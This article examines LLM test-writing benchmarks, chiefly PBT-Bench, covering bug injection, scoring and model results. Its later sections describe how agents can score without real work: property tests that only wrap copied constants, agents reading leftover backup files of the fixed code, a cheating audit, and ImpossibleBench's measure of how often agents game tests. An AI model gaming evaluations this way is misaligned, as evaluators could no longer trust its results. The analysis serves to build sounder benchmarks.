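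A model can also copy the fixed version's output into a test from memory, since all the projects are public. Models did better on pull requests from before 2023 than on later ones. Liu, Luo and colleagues attribute this to training on projects related to SWE-bench, but older tasks might also be easier. The researchers plan to keep adding recently fixed bugs to limit memorization, but this helps only with models trained before those fixes appeared.

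An evaluator could instead ask the agent to cite the sentence in the documentation that supports each expected value. According to *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, it is an open question whether checked links of this kind improve oracles, and plausible explanations without verified links do not establish a benefit. An agent that remembered the 60 for 29 February could easily cite a sentence about leap years.

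## PBT-Bench: requiring properties and input generators

TestExplora restricts what an agent can see but accepts any kind of test, while PBT-Bench also restricts the kind of test. An agent has to derive general properties from a library's documentation and use Hypothesis to check them on generated inputs. Jing and colleagues injected 365 bugs into 40 open-source Python libraries and grouped them into 100 problems.

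The first version of the PBT-Bench paper, from May 2026, states that requiring properties and input generators precludes "trivial passes". The October revision words the point about hard-coded values more softly, which is more accurate because the requirement makes copied constants harder to use but does not prevent them.

### QuickCheck and Hypothesis

Property-based testing spread through QuickCheck, a Haskell library that Koen Claessen and John Hughes presented in 2000. Most common languages now have a similar library, according to Antithesis' *Property-based testing*. David MacIver created Hypothesis, the best-known one for Python.

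Hypothesis strategies are typed and can be combined. `st.integers()` produces integers, `st.lists(st.integers())` produces lists of integers, and the `@st.composite` decorator turns a function into a strategy. The function can draw one value, use it to decide what to draw next, and combine the results into a structured input, such as a calendar entry that ends after it starts.

Programmers who use property-based testing say that finding good properties is the hardest part, according to an interview study by Goldstein and colleagues cited in *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a study of 40 Python projects by Ravi and Coblenz, in which a property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. PBT-Bench measures whether an agent can find good properties.

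### What the agent receives

Each problem starts with a library that contains all of its injected bugs. The agent can read the library's source code, documentation and existing tests, and is told which part of the library to examine. It gets no bug report or fixed version. It saves its tests in a single file.

The main prompt tells the agent to read the documentation first and to leave the source code alone at that stage. The agent should then write at least five test functions, each testing one documented behavior, with `@given` on every function and 200 examples per test. The prompt suggests properties such as round trips (decoding an encoded value returns the original) and comparison with a simple reference model. Jing and colleagues also ran every model with a second prompt, called Baseline, which asks for a failing test and does not mention Hypothesis.

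The documentation is supposed to be the only oracle from outside the program. When Shukla and colleagues prepared the benchmark for their own experiments, they found that the documentation sometimes states properties and "even bugs outright", so an agent can learn of a defect just by reading about it. They replaced the documentation for all 100 problems with new API references based on the libraries' websites, but they do not report how many problems were affected.

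### Choosing the bugs

A language model proposed bugs, and Jing and colleagues reviewed them against a design checklist. The bugs had to meet these conditions:

- The bug violates a general rule in the documentation, so a property exists that can expose it.
- The faulty code lies at least two calls below the public function. An agent that compares the public function with its documentation will not see the fault there.
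- The library's existing tests still pass.
- The inputs that trigger the bug are known precisely, and bugs in the same problem have separate trigger regions.

The third condition also prevents the agent from earning credit by copying assertions from the existing tests. The agent can read all of these tests, and they contain many correct expected values. But they all pass on the buggy library, so their assertions do not expose the injected bugs.

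Automated checks and further human review followed. Two reference models also attempted each problem, and Jing and colleagues dropped any that both solved. The most common faults in the remaining problems were boundary errors (65), wrong references or expressions (56) and inverted conditions (49).

The PBT-Bench website, *Benchmarking AI Agents on Property-Based Bug Discovery*, describes three levels of difficulty, which the researchers assigned before testing any models.

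| Level | Bugs | What a test needs to trigger the bug |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 87 | At most one constraint from the documentation, such as a range of values |
| L2 | 184 | Several constraints at once |
| L3 | 94 | A sequence of calls, or a comparison between several functions |

The paper's abstract says that random inputs from default strategies "almost never" trigger the bugs, which is too strong for some of them. The website's description of L1 includes bugs for which default strategies are enough. One L2 bug is in bidict, a library for dictionaries that can be searched by key or by value. Calling `update()` on a non-empty bidict with another bidict as the argument replaces the old contents instead of merging the two. Once a test makes this call, default strategies trigger the bug about 70% of the time. The difficulty is thinking of the call, since an agent may only pass ordinary dictionaries.

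### Scoring one bug at a time

A problem with several bugs needs a finer rule than fail-to-pass on two versions. Let V be the library with all of its injected bugs, and let Vᵢ be the same library after the harness has reversed only the patch for bug i. A test function earns credit for bug i exactly when

it fails on V and passes on Vᵢ.

The agent finds bug i if at least one of its functions earns this credit. Bug recall is the share of a problem's bugs that the agent finds, averaged over all problems.

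Vᵢ still contains the other bugs, so a good test can expose a bug without earning credit for it. Suppose a problem has two bugs and a broad property test can expose each on 1% of its inputs. To earn credit for the first bug, the test has to pass after the harness reverses that bug's patch, so none of its 200 inputs may trigger the second. If the inputs are drawn independently, the probability of this is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If each bug appeared on 20% of the inputs, the test would fail practically every time on every version and earn credit for neither. The separate trigger regions help here only if the agent writes a separate, focused test for each region, and both prompts ask for focused test functions. A test with one fixed input avoids the problem because that input can lie in only one region.

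PBT-Bench evaluates each test function separately, so wrong tests don't lower an agent's recall. In SWT-Bench, one test that fails on the fixed version makes the agent fail the whole task. In PBT-Bench, an agent unsure whether the sorting program should return [1, 3, 3] or [3, 3, 1] could write one function for each answer and get credit for the correct one. Such guessing would lower the share of useful test functions, which the benchmark reports separately.

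The rule also depends on the original library being correct, and in two cases it is not. According to the bidict documentation, the method `putall`, which adds several items, either adds all of them or changes nothing. Two of the injected bugs break this guarantee, but the original version also breaks it when the method fails for a reason other than a duplicate. A correct test that checks the guarantee for all kinds of failure would therefore still fail after the harness reversed an injected bug, and it would earn no credit. A constant copied from the original library would pass. Jing and colleagues note that scores remain valid because a test that detects only such an old defect never earns credit. However, a broad test that detects both defects still loses credit it deserves.

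### What the requirement does to a constant

In an ordinary unit test, an agent needs one input on which the buggy and fixed versions differ, and the fixed version's output for it. When a generator produces the inputs, the agent no longer chooses the exact input. For a sorting function, the constant [1, 3, 3] is the correct output for only three lists, which are the different orderings of its elements. A test that asserts this constant for random lists of integers fails on the fixed version as soon as the generator produces any other list.

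The second obstacle is generating an input that triggers the bug. If a fraction q of the generated inputs falls in the trigger region, the probability that at least one of 200 independent draws falls there is 1 − (1 − q)^200.

| Share of inputs that trigger the bug | Chance of at least one in 200 draws |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 1% | 87% |
| 1.5% | 95% |
| 5% | over 99.9% |

The number 200 comes from the prompt. The paper sometimes calls it the default, but Hypothesis' default is 100, according to its *Configuring test settings* page. If 0.1% of generated inputs trigger a bug, an agent needs about 2,000 draws to have the same chance of finding it as 200 draws give at 1%. Writing a better generator is usually easier than adding draws. One failed test used `st.integers()` for a bug that needed integers from 32,768 to 65,535. With that range, every draw would trigger the bug instead of very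 few, but the agent has to know the range to use it.

These probabilities are approximate, because Hypothesis tries to avoid repeated inputs and stops when it has none left. According to its documentation, a test over the integers from 0 to 19 runs 20 times, whatever the limit. If one of those 20 values triggers a bug, the test is certain to find it, while 20 independent draws would find it only 64% of the time. For large input spaces, the table's figures also rely on knowing the share q, which depends on how the library chooses values.

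### From a documented rule to a generator

One of the L3 bugs shows how much of the work the generator can take. It is in tomlkit, a library that reads, edits and writes TOML, a format for configuration files. A TOML file divides its settings into tables, and a heading such as `[fruit.apple]` starts the table `apple` inside the table `fruit`. The parts of `fruit` need not stand together, so this is a valid file:

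```toml
[fruit.apple]
[tool.hammer]
[fruit.pear]
[fruit.plum]
```

As Jing and colleagues summarize the documentation, tomlkit reads a table split into out-of-order sections as one table, and such a file survives a round trip. The injected bug makes the merging step store the merged table at the position of the first section instead of the last. When tomlkit writes the file out again, the result defines the same table twice, which TOML forbids.

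The property follows directly from the round trip. If tomlkit reads a text and writes it back unedited, the same text should come out. This applies to every kind of file, so the property alone does not show which inputs trigger the bug. The bug appears only when a file splits one table into at least three sections with other tables between them. A generator of arbitrary text would hardly ever produce a valid heading. Even a generator of valid files would miss the bug if it kept each table in one piece, as most people do when writing such files by hand.

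A suitable generator can be quite small. It takes a few headings and shuffles them:

```python
HEADINGS = ["[a.x]", "[a.y]", "[a.z]", "[b.x]", "[b.y]", "[b.z]"]

@settings(max_examples=200, deadline=None)
@given(st.permutations(HEADINGS))
def test_split_tables_survive(headings):
    text = "\n".join(headings) + "\n"
    assert tomlkit.dumps(tomlkit.parse(text)) == text
```

Three a's and three b's can be arranged in 20 orders. In six of them, at least one table has no two sections next to each other. So even on this strict reading of the trigger condition, 30% of the shuffled files qualify, and 200 draws will practically always include one.

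This test has no hard-coded expected output because the input serves as the expected output. Someone with access to the fixed version would therefore gain nothing from running it, but could learn a lot by reading it, since the difference between the two versions points to the merging of split tables. The fixed code similarly helped EvoSuite find useful inputs on Defects4J.

An agent might also recall from training an input that triggers the bug. The injected bug undoes a fix that tomlkit's developers made in response to a public report, issue 148. Jing and colleagues ran the example from that report. It fails in tomlkit 0.7.2, which predates the fix, and works in 0.8.0. It also works in the benchmark's copy until the injected bug brings the old failure back. A model that memorized the report in training could reproduce the example file, and a unit test that reads and writes only that file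 would earn the credit.

### Constants inside property tests

The requirement concerns the form of a test, and a test can have the form of a property test while working like a unit test. All three of these tests for the quicksort example use `@given`:

```python
@given(st.just([3, 1, 3]))
def test_single_value(items):
    assert quicksort(items) == [1, 3, 3]

@given(st.integers())
def test_unused_input(n):
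    assert quicksort([3, 1, 3]) == [1, 3, 3]

PAIRS = [([3, 1, 3], [1, 3, 3]), ([8, 8, 2], [2, 8, 8])]

@given(st.sampled_from(PAIRS))
def test_table(pair):
    items, expected = pair
    assert quicksort(items) == expected
```

In the first test, the strategy `st.just` always returns the same list. The second test draws up to 200 integers and ignores them. The third picks an input and its output from a table, which an agent could extend to hundreds of copied pairs. Each test fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one.

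Hypothesis also lets a programmer add hard-coded inputs to a property test with the `@example` decorator. According to Hypothesis' *API Reference*, if such an input fails, the library reports the failure without generating any random inputs. An agent that knows an input in the trigger region can add it this way and no longer needs a good generator. It still needs a correct property, because on the fixed version of the code the hard-coded input passes and Hypothesis goes on to random ones. But if the agent also sets `phases=[Phase.explicit]`, Hypothesis runs only the hard-coded inputs, so the property has to hold only for those.

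Reference models are harder to judge. A test that compares `quicksort(items)` with Python's built-in `sorted(items)` is a legitimate property test, and the prompt recommends such comparisons. If the reference model is a pasted copy of the corrected quicksort, the test contains the fixed code instead of a copied output. For a public library, the agent might write that copy from memory. A function that the agent wrote from the documentation falls between these two cases if it resembles the original because there are few ways to write it.

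Banning oracles that compare a program's output with another run or another implementation would exclude many good tests. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent test ten programs, including databases and compilers. In 41% of the tests, the oracle made such a comparison instead of checking a stated condition. The documentation stated the property in 78% of the tests, so a comparison can check a documented property.

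A property can also earn credit without any connection to a specification. Shukla and colleagues describe a chat application that implements one permission rule twice, once to decide whether to show the button for removing a member and once to carry out the removal. The two implementations differed for members of equal rank. An agent that had seen only the code wrote a property test requiring them to match. The test exposed the bug, but the agent proposed changing the correct implementation. A second agent, which had the requirements document, identified the faulty one. Under a fail-to-pass rule, both tests would earn the same credit. The first agent copied no output, but its pass would have the same weakness as a trivial pass, because the agent did not know what the program should do.

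### Who enforces `@given`

The prompt requires every test to use `@given` and forbids relying on fixed inputs alone, but the scoring procedure that Jing and colleagues describe does not check this. The harness collects the test functions, runs each one before and after it reverses a patch, and records whether the function failed and then passed. It scores tests from the Baseline prompt the same way, although none of them used Hypothesis. According to PBT-Bench's website, any independent test that meets the fail-to-pass condition for a bug counts as a discovery. Under the procedure as described, an agent that ignored the `@given` requirement could still score.

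The paper's appendix is consistent with this. None of the sampled failures was a test with only concrete inputs, and the appendix attributes this to the template in the prompt, which makes such tests "syntactically unusual". This explanation describes how agents usually respond to a template, without stating that the harness rejects such tests. A sample of failures also cannot show how many successful tests contained a constant.

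A check for the `@given` decorator would be easy to add, since the program that sorts failed tests into categories already looks for it in the submitted files. But all three quicksort tests above would pass it. Counting the distinct values that a strategy produces would catch `st.just`, but not the test that ignores its input. The count can also mislead. An older article on the Hypothesis website points out that Hypothesis treats a strategy as varied even if it draws random integers and turns every one into 1.

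It would be more reliable for the harness to log the arguments each test passes to the library, so that it could reject tests that always pass the same ones. The harness could also run each test against an input-specific shortcut like those in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*. A test with one constant would accept the shortcut, and so would a test with a table of constants if the shortcut covered the whole table. A property test with a wide generator would usually reject it. Neither check would detect a test that uses a pasted copy of the fixed function, because such a test is as strict as a test can be.

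An agent has to obtain a correct output before it can hard-code it. PBT-Bench withholds the fixed version, but its libraries are public, so an agent with internet access could download the unmodified code. Jing and colleagues blocked internet access in later runs with Claude Code for this reason. The property requirement adds a second barrier. Even if the agent gets the fixed code from memory or through a mistake in the setup, an agent that follows the prompt still has to find a general rule and a generator that reaches the bug.

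### The bugs that properties leave out

This design limits the benchmark to a narrow set of bugs. A bug qualifies only if it breaks a general rule stated in the documentation. The Django bug with the empty tags from SWT-Bench would probably qualify, because saving and reloading should preserve any message. A misleading error message usually would not, since documentation rarely specifies the wording. A bug that violates what every user expects would not qualify either if nobody wrote that expectation down. Lieret and colleagues' filter for SWE-sweep already removed 40% of the candidate bugs, and PBT-Bench's criteria are stricter, since the correct behavior has to follow from the documentation and take the form of a rule.

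Jing and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up a realistic mix of bugs to focus on bugs that properties can expose. They list real defects that correspond to five of the injected bugs, but two of the five match only in the documented rule, not in the cause. A high score would therefore show skill at finding violations of documented rules in Python libraries, but not necessarily at finding bugs in general.

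Some documented rules are also hard to observe. Naziri and colleagues had this problem with cronie, which runs other programs on a schedule. Cronie does not normally show how it has interpreted a line of its configuration, so one of their tests had to exceed a limit in the program to reveal this. PBT-Bench mostly avoids the problem because a test can call a Python library directly and inspect the result. Extending the benchmark to programs like cronie would require bugs whose effects a test can detect, which would further narrow the choice of bugs.

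## PBT-Bench results: did the property requirement change what was measured?

PBT-Bench's two prompts allow a comparison of concrete tests and property tests on the same bugs. Jing and colleagues ran eight language models on all 100 problems three times with each prompt, for a total of 4,800 runs. Every agent had up to 200 tool calls and an hour per problem. With the open-ended Baseline prompt, no agent installed or imported Hypothesis, so these runs produced only concrete example tests. The other prompt, called the property prompt below, requires `@given` on every test.

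The revised paper adds Claude Opus 4.8, run four times with the property prompt and twice with the Baseline prompt. The table shows average bug recall.

| Model | Baseline prompt | Property prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | +5.5 |
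| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | −3.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | +20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | +22.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | −8.0 |

The changes for GLM 5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 are small enough to be due to chance. Opus 4.8 appears to be the newest model with published PBT-Bench scores, so the table doesn't include the newest models now in use.

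### Why the change does not count trivial passes

If some of the Baseline passes were trivial and the property requirement removed them, recall should fall. It rose for seven of the nine models, so something else must have raised it. Let c be the recall lost because copied constants no longer work, and g the net gain from every other difference between the prompts. Then

change in recall = g − c.

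Sonnet 4.6's 6.7-point gain fits c = 0 and g = 6.7 as well as c = 10 and g = 16.7. Grok 4.1 Fast's 8-point loss could mean that it had relied on copied constants or that it writes worse tests with Hypothesis. Estimating c would require a way to recognise copied constants in the successful Baseline tests.

The contribution of copying may well be close to zero. Agents don't get the fixed version under either prompt, so they could copy its output only from memory or through a gap in the setup, such as internet access. In a later experiment, Opus 4.8 reached 78.6% with the property prompt in Claude Code, where Jing and colleagues had blocked internet access, compared with 81.2% in the usual agent software. Downloading the original libraries therefore probably contributed little to the higher score. But Claude Code also had only 15 minutes per problem, and Jing and colleagues did not repeat the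 Baseline prompt under these conditions.

The prompts also set different goals, which affects g. Under the Baseline prompt, the task is to write "a test" that fails on the current library. The prompt mentions at the start that the library may have more than one issue, but only a note at the end instructs the agent to cover as many as possible. The property prompt instructs the agent to cover every documented behavior and not to look for a particular bug first.

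With the Baseline prompt, Opus 4.8 usually stopped after exposing one bug. It wrote an average of 2.0 test functions per problem, compared with 22.2 under the property prompt. Its Baseline tests found about 1.3 bugs per problem, or one for every 1.5 functions, while its property tests found 3.0, or one for every seven functions. Part of this difference in bugs per function comes from the instructions. Under the Baseline prompt, the agent has to rethink any test that passes, while under the property prompt it is supposed to save passing tests too. Still, Opus 4.8 could clearly write concrete tests that expose these bugs, even though it wrote very few of them.

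Opus 4.8 gained more from the property prompt than any of the original eight models, yet it matches the best models under that prompt. This also undermines the earlier suggestion on PBT-Bench's website that the property prompt substitutes for an ability that weaker models lack. That suggestion was based on the original eight models, of which the three that gained most had low Baseline scores. The revised paper therefore treats the difference between the prompts as a diagnostic and recommends ranking agents by their recall under the property prompt.

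Prompt wording can even determine whether the model scores higher or lower with the property prompt than with the Baseline prompt. Jing and colleagues reworded each prompt twice and ran Sonnet 4.6 once with each version. It scored 78.7% and 65.0% with the reworded Baseline prompts, and 76.2% and 84.2% with the reworded property prompts. Depending on which two versions are compared, the property score ranges from 2.5 points lower than the Baseline score to 19.2 points higher.

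### Credit for one bug or recall over all of them

Opus 4.8's behavior also shows why PBT-Bench counts every bug. Many test-writing benchmarks, such as SWT-Bench, give full credit for exposing a single bug. PBT-Bench problems contain 3.65 bugs on average, so the same runs can be scored both ways. The table gives the share of problems on which an agent found at least one bug and the share on which it found all of them.

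| Model | At least one, Baseline | At least one, property | All, Baseline | All, property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 92.7% | 43.0% | 67.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 96.5% | 95.2% | 11.5% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90.0% | 79.7% | 35.3% | 38.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 88.3% | 63.0% | 20.7% | 21.0% |

If finding one bug were enough for credit, Opus 4.8 would rank second among the nine models under the Baseline prompt, and its 41.9-point gain in recall from the property prompt would become a small loss. Five of the nine models, including Sonnet 4.6, would appear to do worse with the property prompt. But eight of the nine found all the bugs more often with that prompt.

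Scoring by recall also limits how much credit an agent can get from one copied constant. If a benchmark gives full credit for catching a single bug, one value copied from the fixed version is enough. In a PBT-Bench problem with four bugs, that value gives a recall of only one quarter. An agent with access to the fixed version could still copy a value for each bug, but it would need an input in every trigger region.

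Newer agents show similar results on a much larger set of faults. *TestSuiteBench* (Vechev, 2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source applications and had them write complete test suites. Each application has an average of 74 mutants, each of which breaks a single requirement. Even the strongest agents' suites caught fewer than 60% of the mutants, although 88% of their tests passed on the correct program. The suites often lacked the relevant combinations of inputs. If exposing one mutant per application had been enough, these agents would probably have scored close to 100%.

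Recall has a drawback too, because it rewards writing as many tests as possible. GLM 5.1 once wrote 96 property tests for one problem, and the harness timed out while scoring them, so all four bugs in that problem counted as missed.

### Framework instructions and property types

Jing and colleagues wrote a shorter version of the property prompt, called the framework-only prompt, to find out which part of the original helped. It keeps the instructions to use `@given`, run 200 examples, work from the documentation and cover the specification instead of looking for one bug. It omits the list of property types (such as round trips and comparison with a simple model), the target of at least five test functions and the step-by-step template.

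The table gives bug recall on the problems that each model attempted with all three prompts.

| Model | Baseline | Framework-only | Full property prompt | Gain from framework | Gain from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 80.8% | 81.0% | +41.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 71.3% | 78.0% | +17.8 | +6.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 78.0% | 79.3% | 84.9% | +1.3 | +5.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.1% | 49.6% | 60.9% | −14.4 | +11.3 |

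For Opus 4.8, the framework instructions account for nearly all of the gain. The model could evidently identify which kinds of properties to look for without further help, once it was instructed to test the whole specification. Qwen 3.6 Plus benefited from both parts. Sonnet 4.6's two gains could be due to chance.

DeepSeek V3.2's large loss comes mostly from trouble with its tools. In 22% of its framework-only runs, it left no test file, usually because its command to create the file lacked the contents. Each of these runs counts as zero recall. On the 42 problems where every run with every prompt produced a file, the framework instructions added 2.9 points, which could be chance, and the rest of the prompt added 9.1. This model seems to have needed the list and the template more than the instruction to be thorough. The comparison is less reliable for the three models other than Opus 4.8,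 because Jing and colleagues ran those models' framework-only prompts months later and on different machines.

The framework-only prompt still combines Hypothesis with the goal of covering the whole specification. Jing and colleagues think the goal probably explains Opus 4.8's gain, but their experiment cannot separate the two. Separating them would take a fourth prompt that sets the same goal but lets the agent write ordinary example tests. If Opus 4.8 also reached about 80% with that prompt, the requirement to write properties would have contributed little to its recall.

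### How the agents missed bugs

The reasons for failure show more directly what the property requirement changed. For each of the eight original models under each of the two prompts, Jing and colleagues sampled 20 cases in which the agent submitted a test file but missed a bug, for a total of 320. A rule-based program sorted the cases by reason for failure, using the test's source code, its results before and after the harness reversed the bug's patch, and the agent's work log.

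| Main reason for missing the bug | Concrete tests | Property tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expected value or property | 59% | 21% |
| Too few inputs | 32% | 0% |
| Test discards the inputs that trigger the bug | 0% | 31% |
| Generator covers the wrong range | 0% | 31% |
| Program under test serves as its own oracle | 8% | 14% |
| Other | 1% | 4% |

The Baseline prompt asks the agent to confirm that its test fails with a meaningful assertion error. An expected value copied from the buggy library makes the test pass, so the agent has to change it. But a value that matches neither the buggy library nor the fixed one makes the test fail just as a bug would, so the agent can easily overlook the mistake.

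The paper's example of this category is a test DeepSeek V3.2 wrote for html5lib, an HTML parser. Jing and colleagues write that the test's expected value is what the buggy parser produces, but also that the test fails on both versions. This explanation is incomplete, because a test that only compared the parser's output with that value would have passed on the buggy version. A clearer example is the flashtext test from TestExplora, in which DeepSeek-R1 wrongly required a search for "Python" to match "Pythonic".

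The 59% may also be too high. The harness reverses one patch at a time, so a correct test for another bug in the same problem also fails both before and after the reversal. Rules based only on that pattern would misclassify the correct test as wrong. This could have happened often. With the Baseline prompt, the eight models missed an average of 45% of the bugs, and problems on which they found nothing account for only 18 percentage points of that. In the other misses, about 60% of the total, at least one test had exposed a different bug in the same problem. The program did not mislabel all of these, since it assigned only two of Step 3.5 Flash's 20 Baseline failures to this category. A reliable figure would require a person to check the expected values against the documentation.

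Some tests, like the earlier quicksort test on [5, 2, 9], miss the bug because they try too few inputs. This accounted for 16 of the 20 sampled Baseline failures from Step 3.5 Flash, which typically wrote a handful of fixed examples.

The property prompt eliminated this type of failure from the sample, but a generator can miss the trigger region too. Hypothesis has a function called `assume` that discards a generated input if it does not meet a condition. Programmers use it to exclude invalid inputs. Agents often excluded valid inputs that would have exposed the bug. Sonnet 4.6, for example, required two values to differ in a test for html5lib, although the bug appeared only when they were equal. The same mistake in the quicksort example would look like this:

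```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sorts(items):
    assume(len(set(items)) == len(items))
    assert Counter(quicksort(items)) == Counter(items)
```

The property is correct, and the generator produces many lists with repeated elements. But the `assume` line discards them all, so the test passes on the buggy version. Failures of this kind made up 15 of GLM 5.1's 20 sampled failures with the property prompt. Jing and colleagues suggest adding a warning to the prompt against discarding inputs that look suspicious, but they have not tested this.

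In other cases, the generator rarely or never produced the values that triggered the bug. DeepSeek V3.2 used arbitrary integers for the expiry time of a cache entry, although the bug appeared only at particular boundary seconds. In another problem, it limited the generated text to letters, numbers, punctuation, symbols and separators, which excluded the control characters needed to expose the bug. For one bug in galois, a library for finite-field arithmetic, the agent generated the right kind of polynomial, but only some random seeds produced one with the necessary factors within 200 examples.

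These weaknesses may be smaller in newer models. In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu had agents implement programs from a specification and told some of them which testing technique to use. When asked to test with random inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol generated many that exercised the same few paths through the code. GPT-6 Astra structured its inputs to reach more of the code and found nontrivial bugs. Its property-based tests also worked as intended when the instructions named a suitable library. However, Luu measured the correctness of the finished programs, so the experiment doesn't show how many existing bugs such tests would find.

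Properties reduce wrong expected values because many, such as round trips, need no separate expected value. With the property prompt, wrong expectations still accounted for 21% of the missed bugs sampled in PBT-Bench, and they persist in newer models. Naziri and colleagues examined 30 failures from property tests that Claude Opus 5 had written for ten programs and judged that nine revealed real faults. They counted incorrect expectations as false alarms, including expectations about behavior that the documentation leaves open. The sample is small, and its share of false alarms among failing tests is not comparable with PBT-Bench's 21% of missed bugs.

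Concrete tests and property tests fail for different reasons, so they may also find different bugs. Sonnet 4.6 found 317 of the 365 bugs in at least two of its three runs with the property prompt. Its Baseline runs found another 30 by the same standard. Three more runs with the property prompt would probably have added some bugs too, so the difference between the two kinds of test probably doesn't account for all 30. On one problem in the galois library, though, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 83% recall with concrete tests and only 58% with properties. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining the two. In its experiments, property tests were good at finding performance problems and unexpected edge cases, while example tests were good at checking specific boundaries and special patterns.

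### The constants that succeeded

The failure analysis suggests that constants are hard to get right when the fixed version is hidden. Agents that could run the new code, as in TestEvo-Bench, almost never got them wrong. PBT-Bench agents had to work out or remember the expected value, and wrong values were the most common reason for failure with concrete tests, even if the 59% figure is somewhat too high. The difficulty varies by model, and Sonnet 4.6 found more than three quarters of the bugs with concrete tests alone.

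The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how agents obtained the constants in their successful tests. With the Baseline prompt, the eight original models found 55% of the bugs on average. In the tests that found those bugs, agents may have derived the expected values from the documentation or remembered the output of a well-known library such as SymPy.

Jing and colleagues do not report a similar analysis of successful tests, apart from looking for signs of cheating. One could sample these tests and check whether the documentation determines each expected value. Constants that include details the documentation doesn't specify would be worth investigating.

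## When the fixed code leaks into the agent's workspace

In PBT-Bench, the fixed version is the original library, so an agent that can read the library's source can copy from it. Jing and colleagues meant to withhold that source, but in some early runs their setup left parts of it in the agent's workspace.

### Backup files in PBT-Bench

PBT-Bench's harness creates each buggy library by patching the original files. Patching programs can save the old version of a file beside the new one, with a name ending in `.orig`, and the harness occasionally left these backups where agents could read them. Each backup contained the correct code from before the patch.

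In the quicksort example, an agent with a backup of the fixed code would see `>=` in one file and `>` in the other. It could also run the backup on [3, 1, 3] and use the result as the expected output in its test, and the test would then pass trivially.

Jing and colleagues searched the agents' work logs for five kinds of action that read a `.orig` backup, such as displaying it or comparing it with another file. They found at least one in 383 of the 4,800 runs (8.0%). They then changed the harness to delete all backups after patching. Each combination of model, prompt and problem had three runs, and they repeated all three if any had read a backup. In total they repeated 672 runs, covering 224 combinations and six of the eight models.

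The other 1,376 combinations kept their original runs, so if an agent read a backup in a way the search missed, its result still counts. But a match in the log means only that the agent read the file. The agent may have opened it by chance while looking through the library, and may not have used it to write its tests.

### What the null result excludes

Jing and colleagues tested whether reading a backup raised recall by comparing runs on the same problem in 160 "mixed" combinations, presumably those in which some runs read a backup and others did not. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether gains and losses balance. It gave p = 0.31, meaning that if reading a backup had no effect, an imbalance at least this large would occur by chance about 31% of the time. They therefore describe the reruns as a hygiene measure rather than a correction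 for inflated scores.

They don't give the average difference or a confidence interval, but we can roughly estimate how precise such a test is. One bug more or less changes recall on an average problem by about 27 points, so we assume that the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error is then 30/√160, or about 2.4 points, and p = 0.31 corresponds to an average difference of about 2.4 points in either direction. If the difference was a gain, the 95% confidence interval would be about −2 to +7 points. On these assumptions, the result makes a benefit of 15 points very unlikely but is compatible with one of 5 points.

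Even a gain of 7 points in 8% of the runs would have raised average recall by only about 0.6 points, so the leak probably had little effect on the overall results, even before the reruns. It could have had a larger effect for a model that read backups often.

The test is less informative about copying. Agents decided whether to open a backup, and stuck agents may have been more likely to look around. Their runs would then have gone worse without the backup, which could hide a real benefit. If "mixed" has the meaning assumed above, the remaining 64 combinations also contribute nothing to the comparison, because agents read a backup in all three runs of each.

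The published result also combines the two prompts. If backups helped only with concrete tests, where a copied output is enough, this would make the effect harder to detect.

Comparing the 672 original runs with their reruns would avoid self-selection by the agents, because the harness determined whether backups were available. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for repair tasks whose project history included the reference fixes. None of the eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks after the researchers removed that history, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points.

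### The cheating audit

Jing and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt that explicitly invited it to cheat. In 30 runs, recall averaged between 0.85 and 0.93. They found no hard-coded assertions, no code that checked the library's version, and no manipulation of file paths. They conclude that the scoring rule withstands attempts to game it through the prompt.

The paper describes this recall as matching normal Baseline performance, but Sonnet 4.6's Baseline average over all 100 problems is 76.7%. The audited runs may have covered easier problems. If they didn't, recall rose under the cheating prompt, which would need explaining.

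It is also hard to interpret the fact that the audit found no hard-coded assertions. An ordinary concrete test compares an output with a constant, so the audit must have looked for something narrower or examined only property tests. Either way, inspecting the finished code cannot reveal whether an output was copied from a backup, because reading the backup leaves a trace only in the work log.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) has a related limit because it detects cheating by recording access to a protected folder. Every recorded access is real, but an agent that cheats in another way counts as honest, so the benchmark's cheating rates are lower bounds. PBT-Bench's 8.0% is likewise best read as a minimum for how often agents read backups.

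The audit was also small. It found no cases in 30 independent runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. All the runs used one model, and evidence from other benchmarks suggests that models differ greatly in how often they take shortcuts.

### How often agents take shortcuts

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this by taking programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changing their tests to contradict the written instructions, so that no program that follows the instructions can pass. One variant changes a single expected value, for example from 2 to 3. Another keeps the correct assertion and adds one that contradicts it. Agents have instructions to report such conflicts and not to write code just to pass the tests, so the share of tasks an agent passes is its cheating rate.

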